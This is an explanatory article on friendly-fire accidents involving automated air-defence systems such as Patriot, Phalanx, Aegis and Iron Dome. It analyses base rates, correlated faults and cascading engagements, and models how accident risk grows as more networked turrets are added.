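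The crew had about a minute to decide. They were watching up to 50 tracks, and the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, according to FlightGlobal. The track met all the criteria, so they launched, and the missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet. FlightGlobal put the range at 25 kilometres. If they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile, which at twice the speed of sound would cover 25 kilometres in about 40 seconds.

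A person therefore approved this shot, but the approval added little protection. The crew's evidence was the symbol and the missing reply, both of which had already gone into the computer's classification, so they had no independent information to check it against.

The American and British investigations emphasised different causes. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command said that the transponder failure had caused the misidentification, that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and that nobody had been negligent. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told parliament that there was no single cause. Besides the transponder, the RAF board listed the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the battery's isolation, and air routes that planners had drawn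 up without considering the Patriots' positions and range.

The British account is more useful for prevention. Some transponders will fail in any large air campaign, so a defence that treats an aircraft on a normal approach as a missile when its transponder does not reply will eventually shoot down a friendly aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every type of IFF failure. Both measures would let a crew discover that their transponder had failed while they could still respond.

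### Rare errors among thousands of friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the same war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of these engagements were certainly successful, and the ninth probably was. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, the Tornado and a US Navy Hornet, killing three people. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft was an F-16 and that the battery had targeted it first.

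The board estimated that the systems made "millions" of observations, each an opportunity for error. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and the coalition had about 60 Patriot fire units, each with its own radar and launchers. If every unit had observed every flight once, they would have made 2.46 million observations, which agrees with the board's estimate. The true figure could be lower, because a radar covers only part of the sky, or higher, because it assesses the same aircraft repeatedly.

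Two shootdowns in 2.46 million observations is a rate of less than one in a million, or one in 20,500 flights. At that rate, most trials with a few hundred aircraft would record no errors, which would look like an excellent result.

The board highlighted three weaknesses. Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air defence systems shared much less information than people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile that a battery engaged. The board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control.

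The ratio of friendly to hostile objects matters so much because of a piece of arithmetic known as the base-rate problem. Suppose that a defence system sees 4,000 friendly tracks for each hostile one. It correctly labels 99 percent of hostile tracks, and it wrongly labels only 0.1 percent of friendly tracks as hostile. For each real threat it then produces 0.99 correct hostile labels on average and 4,000 × 0.001 = 4 false ones. The share of hostile labels that are correct is

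0.99 / (0.99 + 4) = 0.198

or about one in five. In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *r* the number of friendly tracks per hostile one, the share is *d* / (*d* + *r* × *f*). With the same equipment, it changes enormously with the traffic.

| Friendly tracks per hostile track | False hostile labels per real threat | Share of hostile labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
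| 1 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 49.7% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 19.8% |

Even if the system detected every threat, the share of hostile labels that are correct would rise only from 19.8 to 20 percent when there are 4,000 non-threats for every threat. To raise that share to 90 percent, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 36,000.

An independent second check can remove many of the false hostile labels. If IFF clears 95 percent of the friendly aircraft that the first test mislabels, the four false labels fall to 0.2 and about 83 percent of the remaining hostile labels are correct. This holds only if the two checks fail for unrelated reasons. A battery with the wrong codes loses the second check for every aircraft at once, and the share of correct hostile labels drops back to one in five.

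The example is simplified. The 99 and 0.1 percent are round numbers chosen for illustration and do not describe Patriot. The ratio compares a month of flights with a month of missile engagements, but a crew needs to know what is in the sky at that moment. A hostile label is more likely to be correct during a missile raid than on a quiet night. The calculation also classifies each track only once, while real software updates the classification as the object moves. Finally, it assumes that all friendly aircraft are equally likely to be misidentified, when an aircraft descending towards a battery with a dead transponder is far more likely to be misidentified than one cruising overhead.

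A hostile label does not always lead to a launch, because crews can reject it. Patriot crews in Iraq engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 82 percent of their engagements were correct, compared with one in five in the example. They fired on one friendly flight in 20,500, while the example has one false label in 1,000. It is unclear from this comparison how much of the difference came from the software and how much from crews rejecting false labels.

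### Guns that followed the wrong object

Phalanx, the automated ship's gun, has a much shorter range than Patriot and usually fires at whatever is approaching its own ship. In two exercises, it caused damage while the ship's crew were using it against a practice target.

In October 1989 the American amphibious ships El Paso and Iwo Jima were exercising in the Atlantic, about 80 miles south-east of Norfolk, Virginia. Fire from El Paso's Phalanx gun struck Iwo Jima, killing its navigator and injuring another sailor. The Navy gave no reason in its first announcement. According to the now-standard account, the gun hit its target drone, then engaged it again as it fell towards the sea, with Iwo Jima in the line of fire.

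If that account is right, the gun first engaged the correct target, then kept firing at it after destroying it. Falling wreckage still appears on radar as a moving object. The gun needed a way to detect that the drone was already destroyed, or that another ship lay beyond it. Better identification of aircraft would not have saved the navigator, because the drone was the proper target.

The Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E attack jet on 4 June 1996, during a large naval exercise in the Pacific. The jet was towing a target past the ship at 700 feet and 340 knots (630 km/h). Yugiri's crew were supposed to identify the jet and then find and engage the target behind it, but the ship's Phalanx gun fired at the jet, at 50 rounds a second. The engines caught fire, the hydraulics failed and both airmen ejected. A boat from Yugiri rescued them within minutes.

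Newdick (2021), in *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, gives two very different figures for the length of the tow cable. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles (4 km) behind the jet, while a Japanese defence official said it was 100 metres behind. At 340 knots, the target would pass the same point as the jet 23 seconds later on the longer cable and about half a second later on the shorter one. The longer cable would have given the crew ample time to let the jet go by, but with the shorter one a small error in timing or tracking could put the burst into the jet.

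A Japanese navy official at first suspected a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). The official inquiry instead blamed the gunnery officer, who ordered the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain, who failed to notice the mistake, according to the newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (October 1996). A premature order fits the long cable well, since the jet would still have been the nearer object when the gun became free to fire.

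The finding of human error does not rule out a fault in the gun's design. Yugiri's crew had to release the gun at the right moment because the gun could not distinguish an aircraft from a towed target. The target was made of material that reflects radar well so the gun could lock on more easily, but a jet also reflects radar.

### Image classifiers in unfamiliar conditions

Manufacturers have since added infrared and daylight cameras to Phalanx, which help the crew recognise friendly aircraft by sight, as Newdick notes. In a turret like Sky Sentinel, software analyses the image first. Small friendly drones often carry no IFF, so that software may be the only part of the turret that can distinguish a Ukrainian interceptor drone from a Russian attack drone.

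A simple classifier divides its confidence among a fixed set of labels, such as "attack drone", "bird" and "aircraft". It may give a high score to the wrong label when an object was not in its training pictures. The scores are also less reliable when viewing conditions differ from those in the training pictures. If engineers set the firing threshold using clear daylight images, the same threshold can let through many more errors in fog, at night or against low sun. A classifier trained on propeller-driven Shaheds might also have missed the jet-powered type when it appeared. Engineers who loosen the criteria to catch new types risk repeating the mistake made with Patriot, whose description of anti-radiation missiles was too broad.

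Distant objects show even less detail. A Shahed drone has a wingspan of about 2.5 metres. In a camera image 1,920 pixels wide that covers five degrees, it is about 55 pixels across at one kilometre and 27 at two. A bird with a one-metre wingspan is also about 55 pixels across at 400 metres. The radar's range measurement can distinguish the two if the software has matched the right radar track to the object in the image.

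Designers can require the classifier to give the same answer in several frames before the gun fires. But successive frames show the same object from nearly the same angle through the same fog, so whatever fools the classifier in the first frame will probably fool it in the next few. If errors were independent, a classifier that is wrong in 1 percent of frames would be wrong in five in a row once in ten billion sequences. In the worst case, when all five frames share the same error, it would be wrong once in a hundred sequences, as often as with a single frame.

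The base-rate formula illustrates how weather can affect a turret's accuracy. If a turret sees 100 birds and other harmless objects for each attack drone, detects 99 percent of the drones and has a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate, about 91 percent of the objects it labels hostile are drones. If fog cuts detection to 80 percent and raises the false-alarm rate to 1 percent, that share falls to 44 percent. These rates are invented, and a particular turret could do much better or worse.

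The number of drones that Ukraine's turrets have shot down does not show how often the turrets raise false alarms. To measure that, the armed forces would also need to count the birds, friendly drones and empty patches of sky that the software marked as hostile, including those an operator chose not to fire at.

### The American jets lost over Kuwait

Three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" but did not name the weapon. Kuwait has Patriot batteries, which invited comparison with the Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003, but air defences also include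 fighters.

Most of the later evidence suggests that a fighter was responsible. People familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, and that fire from the ground was no longer the leading theory. Rogoway (2026), the editor of the defence news site TWZ, relayed a Wall Street Journal report, citing three sources, that a single F/A-18 had fired three missiles. He could not confirm the report but thought it fitted the damage. One F-15E had spun to the ground with its engines on fire and both tail fins missing, and everyone had survived, which suggests small warheads and shots from behind. Large surface-to-air missiles usually do more damage.

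According to Janes, Iranian pilots gave their own account on state television in June. They claimed that their raid on an American camp in Kuwait had confused Kuwaiti forces so much that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15Es. The pilots had an obvious interest in taking credit, and they dated the raid to the second day of the war, but the F-15Es were lost on the third.

No official finding has settled the matter. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses but does not identify the weapon. The most probable account is still that a Kuwaiti pilot fired on them. If so, the losses are not evidence about automated ground defences and should not be counted as Patriot errors.

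The Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdown of F-15Es shows that identification can fail when a pilot makes the decision. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot on an air defence mission should first send an IFF interrogation and, if no friendly reply comes back, identify the aircraft by eye. He said that a missing reply alone does not justify firing, and that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. Several Iranian drones had just entered Kuwaiti airspace, and a drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before. The Aviationist's *F-15E Pilot Downed Over Iran Had Also Survived Kuwaiti Friendly Fire Shootdown* (2026) described the failure to identify the jets as the most important open question.

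## Faults that spread between linked weapons

Most of the mistakes described so far were confined to one gun, one battery or one ship. When weapons share tracks, identities or software, a mistake in one place can spread by four routes to weapons whose own radars and crews are working properly.

| Route | What goes wrong | How it reaches other weapons | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| False track | Software reports a missile where there is none | The data link carries the track to other crews, who take it as confirmation | Patriot and a US Navy Hornet, 2003 |
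| Lost identity | A friendly aircraft identifies itself, but its identity does not reach the people who decide to fire | Every friendly aircraft in view can lose its label at once | USS Gettysburg, 2024 |
| Shared software error | Every unit runs the same faulty program | The same conditions produce the same error in each unit | IFF fault on Aegis ships, 2024 |
| Reaction to another weapon | One weapon's shots or decoys resemble an attack | Another weapon's radar detects them and the weapon fires | USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991 |

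Cutting the data link blocks only some of the routes by which faults spread. A disconnected weapon no longer receives false tracks from other units, but it also loses their information about friendly aircraft, and disconnecting it does not remove errors already in its software. The RAF board thought that better communications might have saved the Tornado shot down in March 2003. Ten days later, the links between Patriot units helped cause another shootdown.

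### A false track that several crews confirmed

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala, in central Iraq, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. His aircraft was one of two Hornets returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

Patriot crews began seeing false missiles on their screens before the invasion. Riggs, a reporter for a Dallas television station, travelled with the battalion that later fired on White and described the problem in *Blue On Blue* (2004). The battalion's screens sometimes showed friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles, and more often showed missiles where there was nothing. Once, in Kuwait, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations centre and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the television crew that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Riggs put the number of false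 missile tracks during the war in the hundreds.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist who examined both Patriot shootdowns for the US Army, attributed the track behind White's death to electromagnetic interference with the radar. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had exposed Patriot's poor results in the 1991 Gulf War, suggested more specifically that batteries stood so close together that some picked up radar signals from others.

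A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its pulse takes to go out and come back, using the formula *c × t* / 2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the delay. If a pulse from a neighbouring radar arrives a thousandth of a second after the radar has sent its own, and the software treats it as an echo, it calculates an object 150 kilometres away. Several such errors in a row could form a track. John Pike, who ran the research group GlobalSecurity.org, said the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together. This interference would not appear when a battery trained alone.

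The false track was more dangerous because several units reported it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings that US Central Command released. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command post, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected what it thought was the same missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery. The matching reports made the operators at all three places "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

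Matching reports, like repeated camera frames, add little evidence if one fault can produce them all. Suppose the odds of a real missile are 1 to 100 before any report, and each report is ten times as likely if there is a missile as if there isn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by ten.

| Reports received | Chance of a real missile if reports are independent | Chance if one fault produced them all |
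|---|---|---|
| One | 9% | 9% |
| Two | 50% | 9% |
| Three | 91% | 9% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern applies to any network. If the same interference reached both batteries, the second report added almost no evidence. The command post's label added even less, since it rested partly on the first battery's report. A crew could not easily tell this from the screen. Riggs's sources said the symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, and that the computer gave it a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position. It resembled none of the false tracks the crews had learned to distrust.

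The accounts differ on whether the batteries misidentified the Hornet or followed a false track. Central Command said the batteries detected the jet and mistook it for a missile. Hawley (2007) likewise wrote in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, that the jet "was misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile". Ten years later, Hawley gave a fuller explanation, in which the track was false and the Hornet happened to be in the wrong place. The PAC-3 interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on the jet.

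Postol's hypothesis could reconcile the two versions, because the software might have matched a false target with a real aircraft nearby. He also noted that missiles had changed course sharply to reach the friendly jets, which suggests that the tracks and the aircraft were in different places. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators could not replay what the crews saw. The later, more detailed version seems more likely. If it is right, a working transponder on the Hornet might not have helped, because a false track has no aircraft to answer an IFF challenge.

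### How an order to get ready became an order to fire

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept the batteries' launchers on standby as a safeguard, so the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not launch. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before launch.

| Patriot's mode | Launcher on standby | Launcher ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launches only if the operator approves |
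| Automatic | No launch | Launches unless the operator stops it |

When the false track appeared, the tactical director, the officer running the battle from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the computer already had a track that met its criteria, so only the launchers' standby status still prevented a launch. Once the launchers were brought to ready, the first available one fired. Hawley thought the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

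Riggs had reported much the same sequence in 2004, with an order to bring the launchers up followed by an automatic launch of two missiles. The Washington Post wrote that the command post ordered the launch. The order did lead to the launch, but that was apparently not its purpose.

The precaution failed because readying the launchers in automatic mode also authorized them to fire. In semi-automatic mode, a director can ready the launchers and then decide whether to fire. Hawley traced the design to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot's engineers adapted Safeguard's firing logic for their automatic mode, although Patriot works at lower altitudes, where objects are harder to tell apart. The mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

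A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight. An Army board decided that the evidence available after the launch justified aborting the missile, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

The same fault nearly caused a second battery to fire. About 100 miles (160 km) to the south, another Patriot crew saw White's lead aircraft change from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. They had orders to launch, according to Riggs, but they were further back and had more time, so their officers held fire to examine its flight data. A ballistic missile flies much faster than a Hornet, so the data could show the error. The battery that killed White could have called up the same data, but it fired before anyone did.

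The next day that battery's screen displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Because the battery had lost contact with the command post, it had authority to fire by itself, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The Air Force then barred the Patriots from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence, and the Patriots launched nothing more in that campaign.

### Identities that did not reach the ship

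The aircraft that the cruiser Gettysburg fired on in December 2024 were real and friendly, and they could identify themselves by an IFF reply or over Link 16, the data link between American ships and aircraft. According to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an aircraft on Link 16 automatically sends its position and identity, which appear on the fleet's screens. With either method, the ship's equipment has to receive the information, attach it to the right radar track and display it to the crew.

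Gettysburg ran air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the evening of 21 December the carrier launched the group's first strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crews expected. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times describe what went wrong with each source of information, based on the Navy's investigation.

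| Source of information | Problem |
|---|---|
| IFF | Outdated replies on the screens; replies in the newest encrypted mode not displayed; replies not matched to the tracks that ships share |
| Link 16 | Repeated losses over the preceding days, and an outage from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. |
| The ship's main radar | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the missile launches |
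| The radar aircraft overhead | Faults in its radar |
| The flight plan | A briefing that did not reach every unit; a belief on Gettysburg that all friendly aircraft had landed |

If the published times all use the same clock, Link 16 came back more than two hours before the shooting, so its outage alone cannot explain the error. The investigators still listed a problem with the link's position and identity messages among the ship's deficiencies, and found that the crew on watch did not know about the IFF fault. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had taken over as the jets were returning, and the jets appeared on its screens as unknown contacts.

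An "unknown" label means only that the system has not identified an object. That night the crew could easily read it as a warning, because the group was under attack and they thought their own aircraft had already landed. They mistook an approaching Super Hornet, which had just refuelled other jets, for a Houthi anti-ship missile. The captain, Justin Hodges, decided to fire. The launch was not automatic, and the investigators held him responsible for it. They judged the decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available", but acknowledged that earlier events, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor picture of the situation.

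Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time. The first hit the tanker moments after its two crew members ejected. The second chased another Super Hornet, whose pilot accelerated, and passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The ship's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The War Zone reports that the crew did not hear or did not heed calls to cease fire. According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or break off fire for almost five minutes after the first report. Both missiles had left within about a minute, so a prompt order could have prevented only the second launch. With a faster weapon or more ships firing, the same delay could have allowed many more shots.

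The Tornado's identification most likely failed inside the aircraft, and the fault endangered one crew. Gettysburg's problem was at the receiving end, so it could affect every friendly aircraft within the ship's reach. This helps explain why the ship's crew targeted three jets in quick succession.

The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blamed too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members challenging a mistaken decision) on the cruiser, and poor cohesion in the group. It did not mention IFF or Link 16. The investigation supports the criticism of training, since Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. But better teamwork would have had to make up for equipment that was not providing the most useful evidence, and other ships at sea carried the same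 equipment.

### The same error in every unit

A senior Navy officer told reporters that the trouble between IFF and the ships' other systems "was not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". More than 30 American surface warships had fought in the region, and the Navy had found several faults in the Aegis software that posed some risk to their crews. According to The War Zone, by December 2025 the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown correcting Aegis deficiencies, including but not limited to the IFF fault.

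A programming error is present in every copy of the software from the day of installation and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise. Two ships with the same error can therefore make the same mistake without any data link between them. Hardware faults can vary between weapons of the same design. Pins sheared in only some of South Africa's anti-aircraft guns, because each gun had its own history of use.

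Even so, Gettysburg is the only ship known to have shot down a friendly jet while ships were deployed with this fault. The fault removed information but did not itself fire a weapon. On Gettysburg it coincided with a change of watch, an earlier Link 16 outage, reduced radar coverage and a captain who believed that the jets had landed. Other crews may have noticed the fault, or had another way to identify aircraft when they needed one. If a weapon fired automatically based on the software's label, fewer other things would have to go wrong for a fault like this to cause a shootdown.

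Patriot also stayed in service with known faults. Hawley reported that operational tests before the war had found that its software could misclassify tracks, but developers did not fully correct the problem in later upgrades. The crews' training and procedures did not include this information either. A Patriot battery in Jordan also saw false missile tracks before the invasion. An internal Army report, which Pike found on a public military website, concluded that sharing this information with the units in Kuwait could have minimised the problem.

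A shared setting can have the same effect as a shared error. Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) describes an upgrade that made Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, highly sensitive. Gunfire inside Gaza set off the rocket sirens, and the battery at Ashkelon launched an interceptor, which had no target and exploded in the air. The upgraded software was working as intended, because its designers wanted it to miss fewer rockets. Installing an upgrade on a few weapons first would reveal such a mistake before the rest could repeat it, provided that those few meet the conditions that cause it.

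### Decoys that drew a gun's fire

One weapon can also set off another by operating nearby. Warships defend themselves against radar-guided missiles by firing chaff, clouds of small reflective strips that may look like the ship on a missile's radar. On 25 February 1991, off Kuwait, the American battleship Missouri fired chaff, and an automatic gun on its escort, the frigate Jarrett, fired a burst at the chaff.

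According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the accident happened during an Iraqi attack with a Silkworm anti-ship missile, which the British destroyer Gloucester shot down. Missouri launched chaff, and Jarrett's Phalanx gun, which was in automatic mode, fired a quick burst at the chaff from two to three miles away. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the ship. Most bounced off and left dents, but one went through thin metal and crossed a guest cabin. Nobody was hurt.

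The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* treats the attack and the accident as separate events. In this version, the Silkworm missile came before dawn, and Jarrett's gun did not fire because the missile was out of range. That afternoon, after Gloucester had left, the crew of another British destroyer, Exeter, saw smoke ashore and warned that a missile was probably on its way. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. Missouri fired chaff, which drifted between the two American ships, and Jarrett's gun locked on to it.

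The second version is more convincing because it gives a separate sequence for each alert and names the ships present at each one. It also describes a longer chain of events. A fire on land led to a warning, the warning led to the launch of decoys, and the decoys led a gun to fire automatically at a friendly ship, with no enemy missile in the air. People decided to issue the warning and launch the decoys, and both decisions were reasonable for a crew that had faced a real missile that morning.

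The Department of Defense said it did not know why the gun fired, although it wrote that the gun had "malfunctioned". Chaff is meant to look like a target on radar, so a gun that shoots at it may be working as designed. If Jarrett's gun was working as designed, it made an unintended engagement that a repair would not have prevented. Keeping the gun from firing in Missouri's direction would have protected the battleship.

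The chain ended after one burst. Missouri's crew had switched the ship's own four Phalanx guns to automatic during the morning attack, but the guns did not fire then. Neither account mentions any return fire at Jarrett.

### No documented case of many automated weapons firing together

There appears to be no documented accident in which a shared fault made many automated weapons fire at once. A single Patriot launcher engaged the Hornet, Gettysburg fired two missiles on its captain's decision, and only one of Jarrett's guns fired at the chaff. Recent friendly-fire losses do not provide an example either. Central Command said that an American F-16 went down on 4 December 2026 after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

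The nearest case is from Israel, where Iron Dome batteries launched a series of interceptors at machine-gun fire on the night of 25 March 2018, during a Hamas live-fire exercise in Gaza. The system had misidentified the bullets as rockets heading towards the village of Zikim. Gross reports in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing* that Brigadier General Tzvika Haimovitch, the head of Israel's air defences, blamed "oversensitivity" and denied any human or technical error. The army had made the system more sensitive because of unrest along the border.

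Published counts of the interceptors range from 10, in Ahronheim's *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (2018), to about 20, in Gross. The Jewish Chronicle's *Iron Dome detected machine gun fire across the border, officials say* (2018) gave more than a dozen. The War Zone's *Watch Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire* described salvos of five, three and four in residents' videos, a total of 12, although its headline gives 11.

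The false alarm produced many launches in a short time, whatever the exact number. But the case falls short of an automatic mass firing, because the general's remark that "we had five seconds to decide" suggests that operators took part. The accounts refer to more than one battery but don't give a number, so it is unclear how widely the false alarm spread. The launches also led Israeli tanks to shell two Hamas positions, possibly because commanders believed that the exercise had been an attack on Israel.

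The lack of a larger accident is only weak evidence that linked weapons are safe. Armed forces have rarely left many automated weapons free to fire in the same area, and they publish little about their mistakes. The Navy took almost a year to release the Gettysburg investigation and blacked out parts of it, and the full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified. False alarms can easily go unreported when an operator stops the weapon from firing.

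The 15 false missiles on the Patriot screen in April 2003 are more troubling than any of the actual launches. The day before, a Patriot battery had fired two interceptors at a single track. At the same rate, a battery in automatic mode with ready launchers would have tried to fire 30 at the 15 false tracks, which the crews believed were friendly aircraft. The actual battery had the authority to shoot, but it did not fire because its officers had just learned to distrust the screen.

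### How opposing automatic weapons could trigger each other

Jarrett's gun reacted to a friendly ship's decoys. Two hostile forces could in principle set off each other's weapons in a similar way, and the exchange could then continue by itself. No such accident is on record.

Suppose two armies face each other across five kilometres. Each has automatic guns for shooting down drones and automatic launchers that return fire at any position that shoots at it. A gun on one side mistakes a bird for a drone and fires, and some of its bullets land among the other army's positions. That army's sensors locate the gun, and its launchers fire at it. The first army's sensors now detect a real attack, and its launchers fire back.

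In an accidental exchange of fire between opposing automated weapons, only the first burst comes from a misidentification. Every later shot responds to real incoming fire, so a better image classifier would make the exchange less likely to start but could not end it. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems would not help either, because the two sides are enemies.

Several features of present weapons make this less likely. A turret like Sky Sentinel looks for drones and should ignore bullets. Iron Dome normally holds its fire if it predicts that a projectile will land on empty ground, and an interceptor that explodes in the air gives the other side little reason to fire back. An exchange of fire between two purely defensive systems is therefore unlikely to last. The danger comes from connecting a sensitive detector to weapons that return fire at targets on the ground. Iron Dome's radar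 can already track artillery shells and small mortar rounds. In 2018 the tanks returned fire, and afterwards an army official described the situation with Gaza as routine.

The faster each side replied, the further an exchange would go before anyone intervened. If each side took ten seconds to detect a launch and answer it, they could fire 30 salvos between them in five minutes, about as long as the Truman group's battle watch captain went without giving an order to stop. If a person on each side took another minute to approve each reply, there would be time for only four salvos, and either of them could refuse. An exchange could also end sooner if a launcher ran out of ammunition or a salvo landed where no sensor detected it. Whether an exchange grows or dies out depends on how many further shots each shot triggers on average.

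## How the risk of mass casualties grows with the number of weapons

As weapons are added to a network, the risk of mass casualties grows at a rate that depends on how often one weapon fires by accident, how much of that accident risk the weapons share, and how many further firings each firing causes.

Armed forces do not appear to have published any of these figures for automated guns, so this section uses a hypothetical network of 200 turrets, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of firing accidentally. Both numbers are illustrative, as are all other inputs without a named source.

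### Faults that strike one turret at a time

Suppose first that the turrets fail independently, so a fault in one makes no difference to the others. Call the daily chance for one turret *p*. Its chance of getting through the day without an accidental firing is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *N* turrets do so is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, and the chance of at least one accidental firing is whatever remains:

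1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For 200 turrets this comes to about 0.2 percent a day. Over a year, *N* is 200 × 365 = 73,000 turret-days, so the chance of at least one accidental firing is 1 − 0.99999^73,000 = 0.518, or about 52 percent. The expected number of firings is 73,000 × 0.00001 = 0.73 a year. About 48 percent of years would have no accidental firing, 35 percent would have one, and 17 percent would have two or more.

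| Turrets | Expected firings per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 3.6% |
| 50 | 0.18 | 17% |
| 200 | 0.73 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 3.65 | 97% |

The chance of at least one accidental firing at first rises almost in proportion to the number of turrets, then levels off because it cannot exceed 100 percent. The expected number of firings keeps rising as turrets are added.

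A single turret of this kind would fire by accident about once in 274 years, so its crew could work with it for a whole career and reasonably think it safe. The network, however, would have an accident about every 16 months. To reduce the network's risk to 1 percent a year, engineers would have to cut each turret's daily chance of accidental firing to about 1 in 7.3 million, a 73-fold improvement, and then find a way to demonstrate a rate that low.

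### Faults that strike every turret at once

If the faults are independent, accidents almost always happen one at a time. Two or more turrets would fire by accident on the same day about once in 1,400 years. The chance that all 200 do so on a given day is *p*^200, or 10^−1,000.

A common-cause failure makes that second figure meaningless. Analysts usually account for such failures with the beta-factor model. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) used it to study safety equipment on oil and gas installations. In this model, a fraction β (beta) of each unit's failures comes from causes that affect every unit together, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that affect that unit alone.

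Suppose β is 5 percent. Each turret's independent risk is then 0.95 × *p*, and the chance of the shared event is

β × *p* = 0.05 × 0.00001 = 0.0000005 per day

or about once in 5,500 years. It is tempting to take 5 percent of the network's 0.73 firings a year instead and conclude that a mass firing will happen every 27 years. That would count the same event 200 times, because one shared failure appears in the records of all 200 turrets.

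Once in 5,500 years is rare, but it is far more likely than 10^−1,000 per day. That rate is for a single network. If 50 countries each had a network like this, with its own software and suppliers, there would be a mass firing somewhere about every 110 years. If all 50 ran the same software and a fault in it were the shared cause, a mass firing would happen once in 5,500 years but would involve 10,000 turrets.

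A safety office that tracked only the number of accidental firings would probably not notice the difference between a network with shared faults and one without.

| | Independent faults | β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected firings per year | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chance of at least one firing in a year | 52% | 50% |
| Standard deviation of the yearly count | 0.85 | 2.8 |
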